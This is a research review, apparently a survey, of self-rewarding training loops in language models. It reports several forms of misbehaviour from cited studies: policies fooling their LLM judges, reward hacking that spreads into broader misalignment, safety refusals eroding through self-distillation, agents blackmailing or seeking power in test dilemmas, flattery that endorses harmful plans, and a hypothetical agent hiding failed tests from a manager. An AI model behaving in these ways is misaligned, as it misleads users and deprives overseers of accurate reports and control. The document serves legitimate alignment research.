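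The fooled judges mostly accepted ordinary mistakes in fluent solutions. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted the answer.

Wang also trained both policies with the answer key as the reward. The larger policy gained 5.4 points, so the judges were the reason it did not improve when trained on their scores. The smaller policy showed no detectable gain even with the answer key, so its flat accuracy under the better judges is little evidence about their quality.

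A rise in accuracy during training can also mislead. Accuracy on the training attempts rose early in 11 of the 12 pairings. In four of them, Wang found that the policies had mostly become more consistent in giving their most likely answer, which was right about as often as before. This is the sharpening that Fu and colleagues' theory describes.

### Which errors carry over to new questions?

A judge's mistake about one fact mostly affects that fact alone, but a bias against a whole category can spread. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". Over 814 runs, they compared an answer key with various judges that stayed fixed during training.

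On the training questions, judges accepted wrong answers from the models they had trained more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points. On new questions the difference was only 3 points. The models had memorised individual errors that were rewarded. This is consistent with the results on maths, where a convincing way of writing a solution can work on any problem. Yue and Vance likewise found that the effect of rewarding long answers carried over to new questions.

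When a judge wrongly rejects most answers in one category, the model can learn to refuse other questions in that category. The training data for one Llama model contained 12 correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. A strict judge rejected 11 of them, and the model then refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had previously known, on questions it had never trained on. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% right, so it had not forgotten them. A majority vote of five judges caused nearly the same loss. Neither overall accuracy nor the overall refusal rate revealed this loss.

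A simpler reward avoided most of this damage. Yue and Vance rewarded the model for giving the answer that most of its attempts had agreed on before training, and for saying "I don't know" when those attempts disagreed. On average, models trained this way scored within 0.2 points out of 100 of models trained with the answer key. The votes were counted only once, before training, unlike in a loop that counts new votes in every round.

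### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's remedy is to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, and accept the policy's answer only if the two match. When the judge was only told to solve the problem itself, the false-positive rate was still 0.719. Requiring it to write down its answer first lowered the rate to 0.012, even though the policy's answer was still visible.

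The method works because a judge that really answers independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false-positive rate cannot exceed its own error rate on those questions, which was about 7%. Zhou also trained the model using rewards from a version of the judge that never saw the policy's solution. In three runs, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This stopped the scores from inflating, but the model's accuracy at maths stayed flat.

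The experiment was unusually favourable to this remedy. The policy could not reason and answered correctly about 20% of the time, while the same model, acting as judge, solved 93% of the problems. In an ordinary loop both would reason, and the policy's remaining mistakes would tend to be ones the judge also makes. If the judge can solve only 40% of the questions the policy gets wrong, the judge's false-positive rate could be as high as 60%.

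Tests on code show this weakness. When Zhou had judges pick the best of 16 programs, committing first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8B judge. But it increased the gap from 0.59 to 0.64 for a 1.7B judge, whose own programs were mostly wrong.

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found the same with stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote small Python programs, and a search repeatedly kept the two that scored best on visible tests and with the judge, Claude Opus 4.8. No model was trained. On a task about merging number ranges, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs in two runs scored highly but failed hidden tests. Having the judge commit to its own solution first reduced this to zero in both runs. On a task about reading time durations, it instead raised the number of such programs from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75, because the judge's own solution was wrong.

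Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated judges, but has published the data needed to check these counts. The study also suggests an easy precaution: before relying on a judge, have it solve a sample of the tasks and check its solutions. None of the 24 standard judge set-ups in popular evaluation software made the judge commit to its own answer before judging.

### Questions without a single right answer

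Having the judge commit to its own answer before grading works only when a program can check whether two answers match, which it can't do for essays or advice. The judge could still write its own essay first, but two good essays may have little in common. Rewarding similarity to the judge's essay would therefore build a preference for the judge's own style into the reward.

Zhou suggests that a judge could instead commit to written criteria or to tests that a program can run, but leaves this to future work. Tests would help with code. Fixed criteria, which Yuan and colleagues already used in their five-point prompt, offer less protection because the judge still has to decide whether the answer meets them, and a convincing answer can influence that decision.

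Checking the result with a stronger judge has a similar weakness. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained policies on general instructions using judges that reason before scoring. A stronger reference judge also gave these policies high scores, partly because the policies had learned to mislead it too.

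## Do biases always build up across rounds?

Biases don't always build up across rounds. When researchers gave models strong artificial traits and trained fresh copies to imitate their answers, the traits usually faded or stayed level. Traits grew reliably only when one model kept training from round to round on preference pairs that favoured its newest answers. In another study, however, imitation made a political lean grow, and the lean grew faster when the same model kept training than when training restarted from a fresh copy each round.

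### Copied traits mostly fade or stay level

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, a team at the University of Chicago followed seven traits through repeated training. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) The traits were sycophancy, misalignment (here, reckless financial advice), hopelessness, misanthropy, superstitious optimism, pessimism about Nvidia shares, and "bliss", a mystical and effusive tone.

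The team fine-tuned a model on a few examples of one trait and had it answer everyday questions about work, health and personal dilemmas. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on those answers, used that copy's answers to train the next fresh copy, and so on, with no judge choosing among the answers. Because every round restarted from the original model, a trait could carry over only through the answers.

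With little data, results varied widely. Superstitious optimism grew in a small Qwen3 model that had learned it from 24 examples and then trained on 30 or 40 answers per round. When the model learned it from 26 examples instead, it had almost vanished by round six. With 250 or 1,000 answers per round, bliss stayed roughly constant, and in some runs it lasted 20 rounds without growing.

A small difference in how much of a trait each copy picks up can turn growth into decay. If each fresh copy picks up 90% of the trait in the text it learns from, 53% is left after six rounds. If each copy picks up 110%, the trait is 77% stronger instead. When a round contains only 30 answers, chance alone could account for the difference between 90% and 110%.

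The team also had models write free-form documents, to mimic the AI-written web text that future models will learn from. A trait grew in 12 of 270 runs (4%). In the clearest cases, it grew with 30 documents per round but not with 50. The team used extreme examples and searched for amounts of data that favoured growth, so the 4% is not an estimate of how often this would happen in practice. They report no growth in more realistic set-ups.

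Growth was also hard to reproduce. The team repeated a selection of the question-and-answer runs with new random draws. Traits grew in 43 of the 170 repeats that kept the first trait-bearing model, and 36 of those 43 involved hopelessness. Traits grew in only 1 of the 170 repeats that trained a new trait-bearing model, but that result overstates how fragile growth is, because many of the new models never properly learned the trait and so had little to pass on.

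The scoring was noisy too. GPT-4o-mini rated each model's answers to 12 test questions from 1 to 100, and a trait counted as amplified if any score from round four onwards was at least 15 points above that of the first model with the trait. Noise in a single round could therefore push a trait over the threshold, while a steady rise of ten points wouldn't count. For Nvidia pessimism, the scorer rated general caution rather than pessimism about Nvidia.

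### A political lean that grew through imitation

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, found that bias grew more steadily. Each model read excerpts from US news articles and continued them, and the next model trained on those continuations. The researchers raised the share of right-leaning articles among the prompts from 60% to 78% over three rounds to simulate users who return more often if a model serves them well.

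They then had each model continue 1,000 test articles, half from each side, and used a classifier to find the share of continuations that leaned right. A neutral model would score about 0.5. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with control runs on human-written text that had the same political mix:

| Training | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's text, continued | 0.559 | 0.633 | 0.681 | 0.714 |
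| Model's text, restarting | 0.559 | 0.622 | 0.648 | 0.649 |
| Human text, continued | 0.559 | 0.573 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| Human text, restarting | 0.559 | 0.564 | 0.570 | 0.609 |

The changing mix of articles explains some of the rise, since training on human text also raised the score by 0.04 to 0.05. By round three, training on the model's own text had added a further 0.116 under continued training and 0.040 under restarting. With 1,000 test articles, each score has a sampling error of about 0.015, so the 0.116 difference is clear and the 0.040 difference is borderline.

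The simulated users may matter less than the paper suggests. When Llama 2 7B trained on fresh prompts with a fixed share of right-leaning articles, its score rose from 0.580 to 0.746, compared with 0.740 when the share kept growing. But the fixed mix still favoured the right in every round, whereas the Chicago team's questions favoured no trait.

A bias can also shrink or reverse. Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, trained small models on tweets by US senators mixed with tweets generated by earlier models, starting each round from a fresh base model. Over 20 rounds, strongly partisan mixes became more moderate, moderately left-leaning ones moved further left, and moderately right-leaning ones ended up left-leaning. Every run seems to have been heading for the same point slightly left of centre. If so, whether a bias grows or shrinks depends on which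 side of that point it starts.

Not every bias grew in Wang, Cai and colleagues' loops either. In mathematics, the gap in accuracy between easy school problems and hard olympiad problems shrank over the rounds, but accuracy fell as well. For example, if a model's accuracy fell from 80% to 60% on easy problems and from 40% to 30% on hard ones, the gap would narrow from 40 to 30 points.

### Why favouring the newest answers makes traits grow

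In its DPO experiments, the Chicago team continued training a small Qwen3 model. In every pair, the preferred answer came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original model. No judge compared the answers, because the team wanted to simulate users who always prefer the newest version.

In the DPO experiments in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, superstitious optimism and bliss grew over a wide range of settings, reaching an extreme in some runs. Misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment hardly at all. The team's online summary adds sycophancy to the list, but the DPO experiments covered only the four traits above.

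Part of this growth follows from the labels. If the latest model is more superstitious than the original, superstition is more common among the preferred answers, and DPO reinforces it. With unlimited data and training, DPO would give each answer an implicit reward equal to *L*, the log of how much more likely the latest model makes it than the original does, apart from a constant. The next model's log-ratio would then be

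$$\text{continued: } L_{\text{next}} = L + \frac{L}{\beta}, \qquad \text{restarting: } L_{\text{next}} = \frac{L}{\beta}$$

Suppose the latest model has doubled the odds of a superstitious answer over a plain one. With β at 0.4, the highest value the team tried, one ideal round of continued training would raise those odds to about 11 times the original. Restarting would raise them to 5.7 times the original, so in theory the trait should grow either way.

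In the experiments, however, restarting almost eliminated the growth. The most likely reason is that training stopped far short of the ideal, after one pass through 40 to 160 pairs. A restarted model has to learn the trait again from those few pairs, while a continued model builds on the small changes from earlier rounds. With 600 pairs per round and a constant learning rate, restarted models did become somewhat more superstitious, but the rise stopped after the second round. Restarting therefore seems to limit a trait to the level a model can learn in one round.

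The experiment can't separate the effect of the starting weights from that of the moving reference model, because restarting reset both.

The trait scores in the first DPO rounds were very close to the original model's, but some traits later became extreme. A developer who tests only the first update could miss a bias that later becomes obvious. Superstition also grew when the rejected answers came from the model two rounds back, so the growth didn't depend on comparing with the original model.

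Hopelessness grew reliably when the team combined continued training with labels that favoured the trait. Continued training alone was not enough. When the team continued from the last model with plain fine-tuning, hopelessness grew or collapsed much as it had with restarting, and continued training on documents produced no clear growth.

### Continued DPO without a growing bias

In an ordinary self-rewarding loop, where one model writes both answers in a pair, a trait unrelated to the judge's choices is equally common among preferred and rejected answers. The labels therefore do not push the trait in either direction.

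A preliminary experiment by Wang, Cai and colleagues fits this. They ran DPO on the news task and built the pairs using only a writing-quality score. The share of right-leaning continuations fell from 0.631 to 0.613 over three rounds of continued training, and to 0.625 with restarting. Both changes are about the size of the sampling error, so they are better evidence of a flat bias than of a falling one. In a third run, which reused the same prompts, the share rose to 0.676 and then fell to 0.646. The quality score improved in all three runs, as expected, since it was also used to choose the pairs.

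Some self-rewarding methods come closer to the Chicago team's set-up. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the preferred and rejected answers in an ordinary loop became so alike that the gap between their scores shrank to a ninth. They therefore took most rejected answers from the original model and preferred answers from a model one step ahead, while the current model still judged every answer. Together, these changes raised Llama 3.1 8B's best length-controlled win rate from 19.9% to 27.9%.

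However, this method makes any habit the model has picked up since the start more common among the preferred answers, even if the habit doesn't affect the judge's scores. Answers reached 2,063 characters after two rounds with it, compared with 1,882 after four ordinary rounds. The evaluation measured benchmark scores but not habits such as flattery, so it is unknown whether the method amplifies them.

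Here are the main results together:

| Training | Each round starts from | What the data favours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, seven traits | Original model | No trait in particular | Mostly faded or flat |
| DPO, newest answers preferred | Latest model | Whatever trait has grown | Grew in most settings |
| DPO, newest answers preferred | Original model | Whatever trait has grown | Mostly flat |
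| Imitation, news | Latest model | Right-leaning articles | Grew fastest |
| Imitation, news | Original model | Right-leaning articles | Grew more slowly |
| DPO, news | Either | Well-written text | Roughly flat |

Biases grew most when something in the data favoured them in every round and the model kept what it had learned in earlier rounds. Removing either condition slowed or stopped the growth in most of these experiments.

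### Does growth ruin the answers?

In the Chicago team's imitation runs, the answers usually got worse as a trait grew, and some of the highest trait scores came from broken models. One superstitious model ended up writing almost nothing but lucky emojis, and GPT-4o-mini gave it close to the maximum score for superstition. Hopeless models repeated apologies, and misaligned documents turned into short, repetitive insults.

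The team sees this as a natural defence, since nobody would want to release such a model. In a self-rewarding loop, a competent judge would probably also reject strings of emojis before they reached the training data.

With DPO, most models kept high coherence scores as superstition grew, although their sentences became much shorter. The branching factor, which is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between at each step, rose along with superstition, so the models had not simply settled on one phrase. But in three runs, the branching factor dropped sharply and coherence broke down. All three combined a weak penalty with many pairs per round.

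A lower learning rate may explain some of the difference. The peak rate for DPO was one fifteenth of that for imitation, and when the team raised it, DPO models became incoherent too.

Flattery is a worrying exception among the imitation runs. The models that became more flattering repeated the same patterns of praise, but they stayed fluent while congratulating users on plans such as stopping their medication. Checking for incoherence would therefore be a poor way to detect a trait like this.

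### Does keeping old data help?

Keeping the original human text and every earlier round's output in the training set can also limit a growing bias. When Wang, Cai and colleagues did this, the original text made up a quarter of the data by round three. The method slowed the growth of the political lean in a small Qwen2.5 model but did not stop it, and it did not slow the growth in Llama 2 7B under continued training. On a separate test of whether models prefer factual writing to creative writing, it kept the bias close to the level reached with human text.

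Holistic AI's *Bias Amplification*, an earlier experiment with GPT-2, also found that keeping old data did not stop a political lean from growing, even when it kept the text from deteriorating. This may be because the old data includes text from earlier rounds, which already carries some of the bias.

Fresh human text may work better. On one set of tweets, Kovač and colleagues found almost no loss of quality or variety over 20 rounds when model-written text made up one sixteenth of the new data. The losses grew as that share increased and levelled off once it reached half. They did not vary the share in this way when measuring political lean.

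On the news task, the best remedy Wang, Cai and colleagues found was to choose the training text more carefully. The model wrote at least four continuations per prompt, and a scoring rule favoured fluent ones that resembled the article's real continuation. The researchers also drew more examples from left-leaning articles. The method slowed the bias more than keeping old data did, but it needs human text for comparison, which an open-ended self-rewarding loop doesn't have.

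### What restarting costs a developer

Restarting limits biases but can limit useful learning too. The Chicago team recommends it as the defence best supported by their results, but says in an online summary that it is probably unrealistic because providers want improvements to accumulate. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes the same trade-off, in which restarting throws away earlier computation, while continuing can reduce the variety of a model's answers and leave it with bad behaviour that later rounds cannot undo.

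However, improvements can also pass through the data. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) restarted from the base model each round and trained it on the previous model's solutions, keeping only those with correct final answers. On competition mathematics, PaLM 2-L reached 41% accuracy after two rounds and 41.9% after three. One round with three times as many solutions per problem reached 40.3%, so the later rounds helped more than extra data from the first model did.

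The same paper compared two ways of training on programming problems, restarting from the base model and continuing to train the current one. Both did about equally well on the kind of problem in the training data, but the restarted model did substantially better on a different programming test. *Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation* (2025) also found an advantage in starting from the base model. A model that started from a fine-tuned version performed 96% as well on average.

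The mathematics and programming results relied on outside checks of correctness, which advice and essays lack. On those tasks, a restarted model would copy the previous model's biases along with its skills, because restarting does not itself separate the two. Both may disappear if a round has too little data, but a large round may pass them on, as when bliss survived for many rounds in the imitation runs. In a self-rewarding loop, restarting would also undo any improvement in the judge, unless the developer kept the latest model for grading.

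Some methods compromise between restarting and continuing. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* describes starting each round from a weighted average of the previous round's initial and final policies. *TPMM-DPO* instead merges past models to make the next reference model. In its experiments, ordinary iterative DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 28.7% in round two and fell to 23.4% in round three. The round-three win rate was 31.6% when the reference was a simple average of past models, and 38.8% when the merge used learned weights. These win rates measure answer quality, so they don't show whether merging also keeps a bias from growing.

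## Do growing biases show that the model's values have changed?

Growing biases alone don't show that a model's values have changed. A bias that grows over several rounds shows that training keeps rewarding something, but longer answers or higher scores can come from a change of style or from a habit that one judge happens to score highly. *Value drift* means a lasting change in what a model favours across many situations, including ones unrelated to its training prompts. Narrow training sometimes changes how a model behaves in other situations, for better or worse, so value drift could happen in a self-rewarding loop. Most of the experiments described so far did not include the measurements needed to detect it.

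### Four explanations for one trend

Suppose a model trains on its own graded answers to requests for business advice, and in each round more of the answers endorse the user's plan.

If a model becomes more encouraging about people's plans over rounds of training, only its style may have changed, and it may still advise against bad plans. It may instead have learned what scores well with this particular judge. If the grading prompt gives points for addressing the request directly, endorsing a plan may earn them more reliably than questioning it. The judge's standard may also have moved, so that an endorsement now scores above a sound warning that would have scored higher in round one. Or the model may have become more inclined to tell people what they hope to hear. As a coding agent, it might then leave a failed test out of its report to a manager who wants good news.

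These explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | On new prompts | With new judges | When developers try to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit of style | The style appears almost everywhere, but the advice itself stays the same | Scores rise only if the judge likes the style | An instruction or a small penalty removes it |
| Way to please one judge | The habit appears where tasks resemble the graded ones | Much of the gain in score disappears | Training with a different judge or grading prompt removes it |
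| Changed standard of judgment | Answers to other tasks may not change at all | Earlier judges disagree with the latest one about the same answers | Correcting the policy works only until the latest judge labels another round |
| Changed disposition | The model makes different choices in unrelated situations, with no grading involved | Independent judges agree that its choices have changed | Correcting it on the training prompts leaves it in place elsewhere |

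Several of these can be true at once, and a changed standard could change the model's disposition if the judge keeps choosing the training data. New judges are also a weaker test than the table suggests, because the same trick can work on many judges. In Zhou's experiment on school maths, judges from other model families also accepted more of the trained model's wrong answers.

### The argument that self-judging is a special case

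In most preference training, the reward comes from outside the policy. A policy that pads its answers for a frozen judge has learned what the judge rewards, but it might still mark those answers down if asked to grade them, because its own standard could have survived the training.

A self-rewarding loop gives less reason to expect the model's values to stay the same. The model itself judges which answer is better, and training changes the network that makes this judgment. If the model preferred a concise answer to a padded one in round one but prefers the padded one in round five, its standard for a good answer has changed. On this argument, a model's standards for what is good are a large part of its values.

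There is some evidence that training shifts a judge's standards. In *Meta-Rewarding*, for example, the judge gave higher scores to the same earlier answers after two rounds of training. It is harder to show that this change in scoring reflects a change in the model's values.

### One model, several standards

A grading prompt sets one narrow task, and a model can apply quite different standards when the task changes. Changing the grading prompt changed how well Yuan and colleagues' model matched human rankings, and Zhou's judge rejected almost all wrong answers once it had to write its own answer first. The way Zhou's judge was asked determined whether it used what it knew, so it would be odd to say that it valued correctness only when it had to write its own answer.

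Different ways of measuring a model's preferences can also conflict, as Mistral 7B's written grades and implicit rewards did. Mistral was a poor grader, so a stronger model may be more consistent. But when a model's written grades and implicit rewards often disagree, a shift in the grades is weak evidence about the preferences that guide its writing, and even weaker evidence about how it acts as an agent.

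The kind of bias matters too. A preference for whichever judgment comes first, like the one that grew in *Meta-Rewarding*, doesn't correspond to anything a model could pursue in another setting. A model that writes long answers as a chatbot will probably also write long reports as an agent, but this doesn't affect anyone's interests much. Agreement with users, political stances and tolerance of rule-breaking all have obvious counterparts in other situations, so a small growth in one of these would be more worrying than a doubling of length.

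Many shifts disappear when the prompt changes, which suggests that they are narrow, but they may only be hidden. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common fixes can leave misbehaviour hidden until certain cues appear in the prompt. A model could therefore pass a test with ordinary prompts and still misbehave in the setting where it learned to.

### When reward hacking spreads

The best reason to take value drift seriously is *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow fault makes it misbehave on unrelated prompts. Betley and colleagues found this effect in 2025 after fine-tuning a model on insecure code. The same year, *School of Reward Hacks* extended the claim to reward hacking. According to its subtitle, hacking harmless tasks generalises to misaligned behaviour.

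*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) followed models during training and found that misalignment rose clearly around the time they began to hack their reward, but not in runs that never learned to hack. This is a correlation, and the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways, but a second result makes a causal link more likely. Some models were trained with an *inoculation prompt*, which presents hacking as acceptable in that setting, and their misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that had never hacked. The broader effect of training on a behaviour therefore seems to depend on what the behaviour means in context, as well as on the behaviour itself.

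By that reasoning, padding an answer should spread little when the judging instructions call for thoroughness, because nothing marks it as cheating. Self-praise written only to raise a score, as in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, is closer to a hack. No experiment here directly compares the two.

*Shallow Beliefs* also tested whether a model could get the benefit of inoculation without the prompt, by training it on synthetic documents saying that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The model then professed this belief far more often, even under hostile questioning and in debate, and described its own hacking more favourably. But the training did not prevent misalignment from spreading. This result counts against treating a model's standard of judgment as a direct guide to its values, because the model judged its own outputs differently after training but its conduct did not follow from that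 judgment.

### Refusals that erode over many rounds

Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, found that a model can lose much of its safety training by learning repeatedly from itself. In *self-distillation*, a model plays both teacher and student. The teacher sees the prompt *x* and some extra text *f*, the student sees only the prompt, and training pulls the student's word-by-word probabilities towards the teacher's. If one round worked perfectly, the result would be

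$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) = \pi_t(y \mid x, f)$$

The updated student then becomes the next teacher. This resembles a self-rewarding loop because the reference point moves and training continues, but there is no judge and no preference pair.

The researchers used 20 harmful requests that the starting models either refused or answered safely. The extra text was a harmless cue such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". They then measured how often the models complied with 440 other harmful requests from a benchmark called SORRY-Bench. These results are for the version in which the model writes its training answers with the extra text in view:

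| Training | Qwen3 14B | Phi-4 14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 26% |
| 20 harmful requests, "Excellent" | 97% | 94% |
| 20 harmful requests, comments from a simulated user | up to 64% | not tested |
| Selected harmless requests, "Excellent" | 83% | 70% |

The simulated user had instructions to accept refusals and often praised them. When the model wrote its answers without seeing the cue, "Excellent" had a weaker effect, and compliance reached 47–57%. The cue "Do not help with my request" left misalignment about the same or reduced it. The effect grew with model size, and Qwen3 32B's compliance rate was 64 percentage points higher after training than before.

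Adding "Excellent" to a prompt did not make the starting model more compliant. By the formula, one perfect round would not have made it more compliant either, so checking the cue's immediate effect would not have revealed the risk. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the cue slightly shifts the probabilities of the first few words and that repetition amplifies the shift. Most of the measured change was indeed at the start of the answers.

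A refusal often depends on its opening words, so the models may have lost a habit of refusing without acquiring any wish to do harm. The change spread across many topics but affected only one kind of behaviour, helping with requests, so we can't infer from it whether the models would also deceive a user who had asked for nothing harmful.

The researchers chose the point in training at which misalignment was highest, excluding models that gave degenerate answers more than 5% of the time, so the figures show how far the effect can go. Randomly generated harmless prompts did not cause misalignment. The researchers found harmless prompts that did by using a search that compared the safe model's answers with those of an already misaligned model.

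Safety can also decline when a model trains itself to solve problems. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) tracked refusals in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models during 500 steps of training with two self-improvement methods. The models refused 96–99% of harmful requests at first, but their refusal rates fell by about 15 to 20 percentage points within 200 steps. The paper calls this an inherent risk of unconstrained self-evolution.

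An experiment in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) suggests that the loop may not be what makes models less safe. It used Absolute Zero, one of the same two methods, in which a model invents problems and learns by solving them. The researchers collected every problem that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model had solved correctly, then fine-tuned the original model on those solutions. The fine-tuned model behaved safely in 52.25% of cases, compared with 63.5% for the model trained through the loop. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers to harmless problems was enough to reduce safety, and reduced it more than the loop did. Researchers who find fewer refusals after several self-judged rounds would need a similar control before attributing the change to the judge.

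### When better behaviour stays narrow

Deliberate attempts to improve a model's character often carry over less than developers hope. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent can protect itself or its goals by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. They trained Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's older models, on several kinds of example:

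| Training data | Size in tokens | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on dilemmas like the test eventually almost eliminated misconduct on the test, but it did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits, where the model trained on advice did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such dilemmas, almost never used blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have concluded that the model's values had changed, when it had mostly learned a habit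 limited to situations like those in its training.

Even behaviour that seemed part of the model's character depended partly on the prompt. In one of the dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) likewise writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

If deliberate moral training can have such narrow effects, an accidental preference for long answers seems unlikely to affect how a model behaves elsewhere. But Kutasov and colleagues found that some training did carry over, mostly when it taught reasons as well as actions. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefits of training on constitution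 documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding loop trains only on answers, but *Meta-Rewarding* also trains on the judge's written judgments, so the model also learns the judge's reasons. If explanations are what make training spread, a shift in the judge could more plausibly change the model's disposition under *Meta-Rewarding*. This is speculation, because the researchers did not test the model's conduct on unrelated dilemmas.

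The advice experiment partly resembled self-judging, because Claude Sonnet 4 drafted the scenarios and Claude then reviewed and rewrote the answers using the relevant part of the constitution. Without that final rewriting, the rate of misconduct was 19% instead of about 1%, so most of the benefit can come from a model criticizing its own kind of writing. But filtering examples with the preference model from Claude's ordinary training gave worse results than using a judge told exactly what to look for. The team thinks the preference model, like Claude, was poor at recognizing good conduct in these dilemmas. A model that judges and trains on its own answers could have the same problem.

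What a model learned earlier also affects how widely the effects of new training spread. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of good behaviour before the usual alignment fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on the specification in the earlier documents. The same preference pairs from a self-rewarding loop may therefore change one model's style only and have wider effects on another.

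### Which stage of training sets a model's stances?

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) investigates when in training models acquire their opinions. It uses "value drift" for any shift in the stances a model expresses, a looser meaning than the one here. Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters answered 550 questions five times each, covering 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing, and two of the researchers agreed with 92% of its labels on a sample of 100.

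Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly. When the 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, its share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 points, mostly in the first 9% of training. The same model trained instead on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, became 15 points more supportive. These shifts match the stances in the data, where about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

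Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training on two standard datasets then did little to change these stances, because the preferred and rejected answers differed mainly in style, such as tone and wordiness. Their own figures are less clear-cut. On climate change, support rose by 20 points under one of the three methods they tried and by 27 under another, which is more than the change that Alpaca produced on immigration. Under DPO, the share of neutral answers fell modestly, by 10 to 13 points, on the three topics in the table.

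The researchers tested preference training with a clear signal, using 9,453 pairs of answers, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. When they labelled the supportive answers on immigration as better, DPO raised the model's support by 53 points. When they reversed the labels, the model moved only part of the way towards opposition. DPO was most effective at strengthening a stance the model already leaned towards. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model changed support by at most 2 points in either direction.

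None of these models graded its own answers, but the results suggest that a self-rewarding loop would be most likely to shift opinions when the judge favours answers that share the model's existing opinion. The labels would then match the model's starting lean, and DPO had its largest effect in that case. A judge that ignores stance should leave opinions roughly where they were, as in the news experiment with pairs chosen for writing quality. Developers could easily check whether a judge favours the model's opinion by classifying the stances in each round's preferred and rejected answers.

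### A self-judged round that changed behaviour elsewhere

*SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026), a project by Apple and Johns Hopkins University, is the clearest case in this section's experiments of a model grading its own answers. The researchers started with Qwen 3.6-27B and a written specification of good behaviour, adapted mainly from Claude's constitution. The model first wrote 14,274 prompts about ethical dilemmas and the marking criteria for each. The prompts came in pairs that differ by one decisive fact, such as whether the agent has proper authorisation.

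The same model then graded answers in two ways. One score is the share of the prompt's own criteria that the answer meets, and the other is the share of the specification's eight sections that it follows. For reinforcement learning, the reward is their product:

$$R = R_{\text{criteria}} \times R_{\text{spec}}$$

An answer that meets three of four criteria scores 0.75 if it follows all eight sections and 0.375 if it follows only four. In a separate fine-tuning version, the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt and trained on the one that met the most criteria, provided it followed the whole specification.

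The training prompts were single chat messages. The tests included agents that use tools over many steps:

| Test | Before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score on harmful tool-use requests | 22.6 | 14.8 | 14.9 |
| Blackmail, leaking secrets or lethal action | 79.1% | 3.8% | 9.0% |
| Power-seeking answers | 56.6% | 19.7% | 28.9% |
| Correct answers after a user objects | 84.2% | 86.3% | 85.9% |

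Performance on harmless versions of the tool-use tasks did not fall. So one round of self-judged training can change what a model does in a different format, even when no judge is scoring it. Length and win rates cannot provide this kind of evidence. The result also shows that a self-judging loop can improve a model's conduct, although Zhang and colleagues' loop concerned ethics from the start, and the test dilemmas are related to those in training. A loop that rewards general helpfulness might not have this effect.

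The judge was the same model each time, but the grading instructions made a large difference. With the specification score alone, the harm score rose to 26.7, worse than before training. With the criteria alone, it fell to 16.1, but the training was ineffective against blackmail and similar misconduct. A phrase like "the model's own standard" therefore leaves out much of what determined the result.

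Much of the improvement also depended on the model reasoning explicitly before it answered, though some persisted without that reasoning. When Zhang and colleagues turned it off, the misconduct rate in the blackmail group of tests was 38.4% for the fine-tuned model and 32.5% for the one trained with reinforcement learning, against 84.0% for the original.

The experiment covers only one round, so it can't show whether such changes accumulate. The researchers suggest repeating the process with the improved model as the new task designer. They also acknowledge that the method amplifies the model's interpretation of the specification and could reinforce flawed or narrow values. If the model misreads a rule, it can write a dilemma around the misreading and then reward itself for the wrong answer.

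### A test that would tell the explanations apart

Researchers could settle most of this question by having each round's judge score the same set of answers and by testing each round's policy on dilemmas unrelated to the training prompts.
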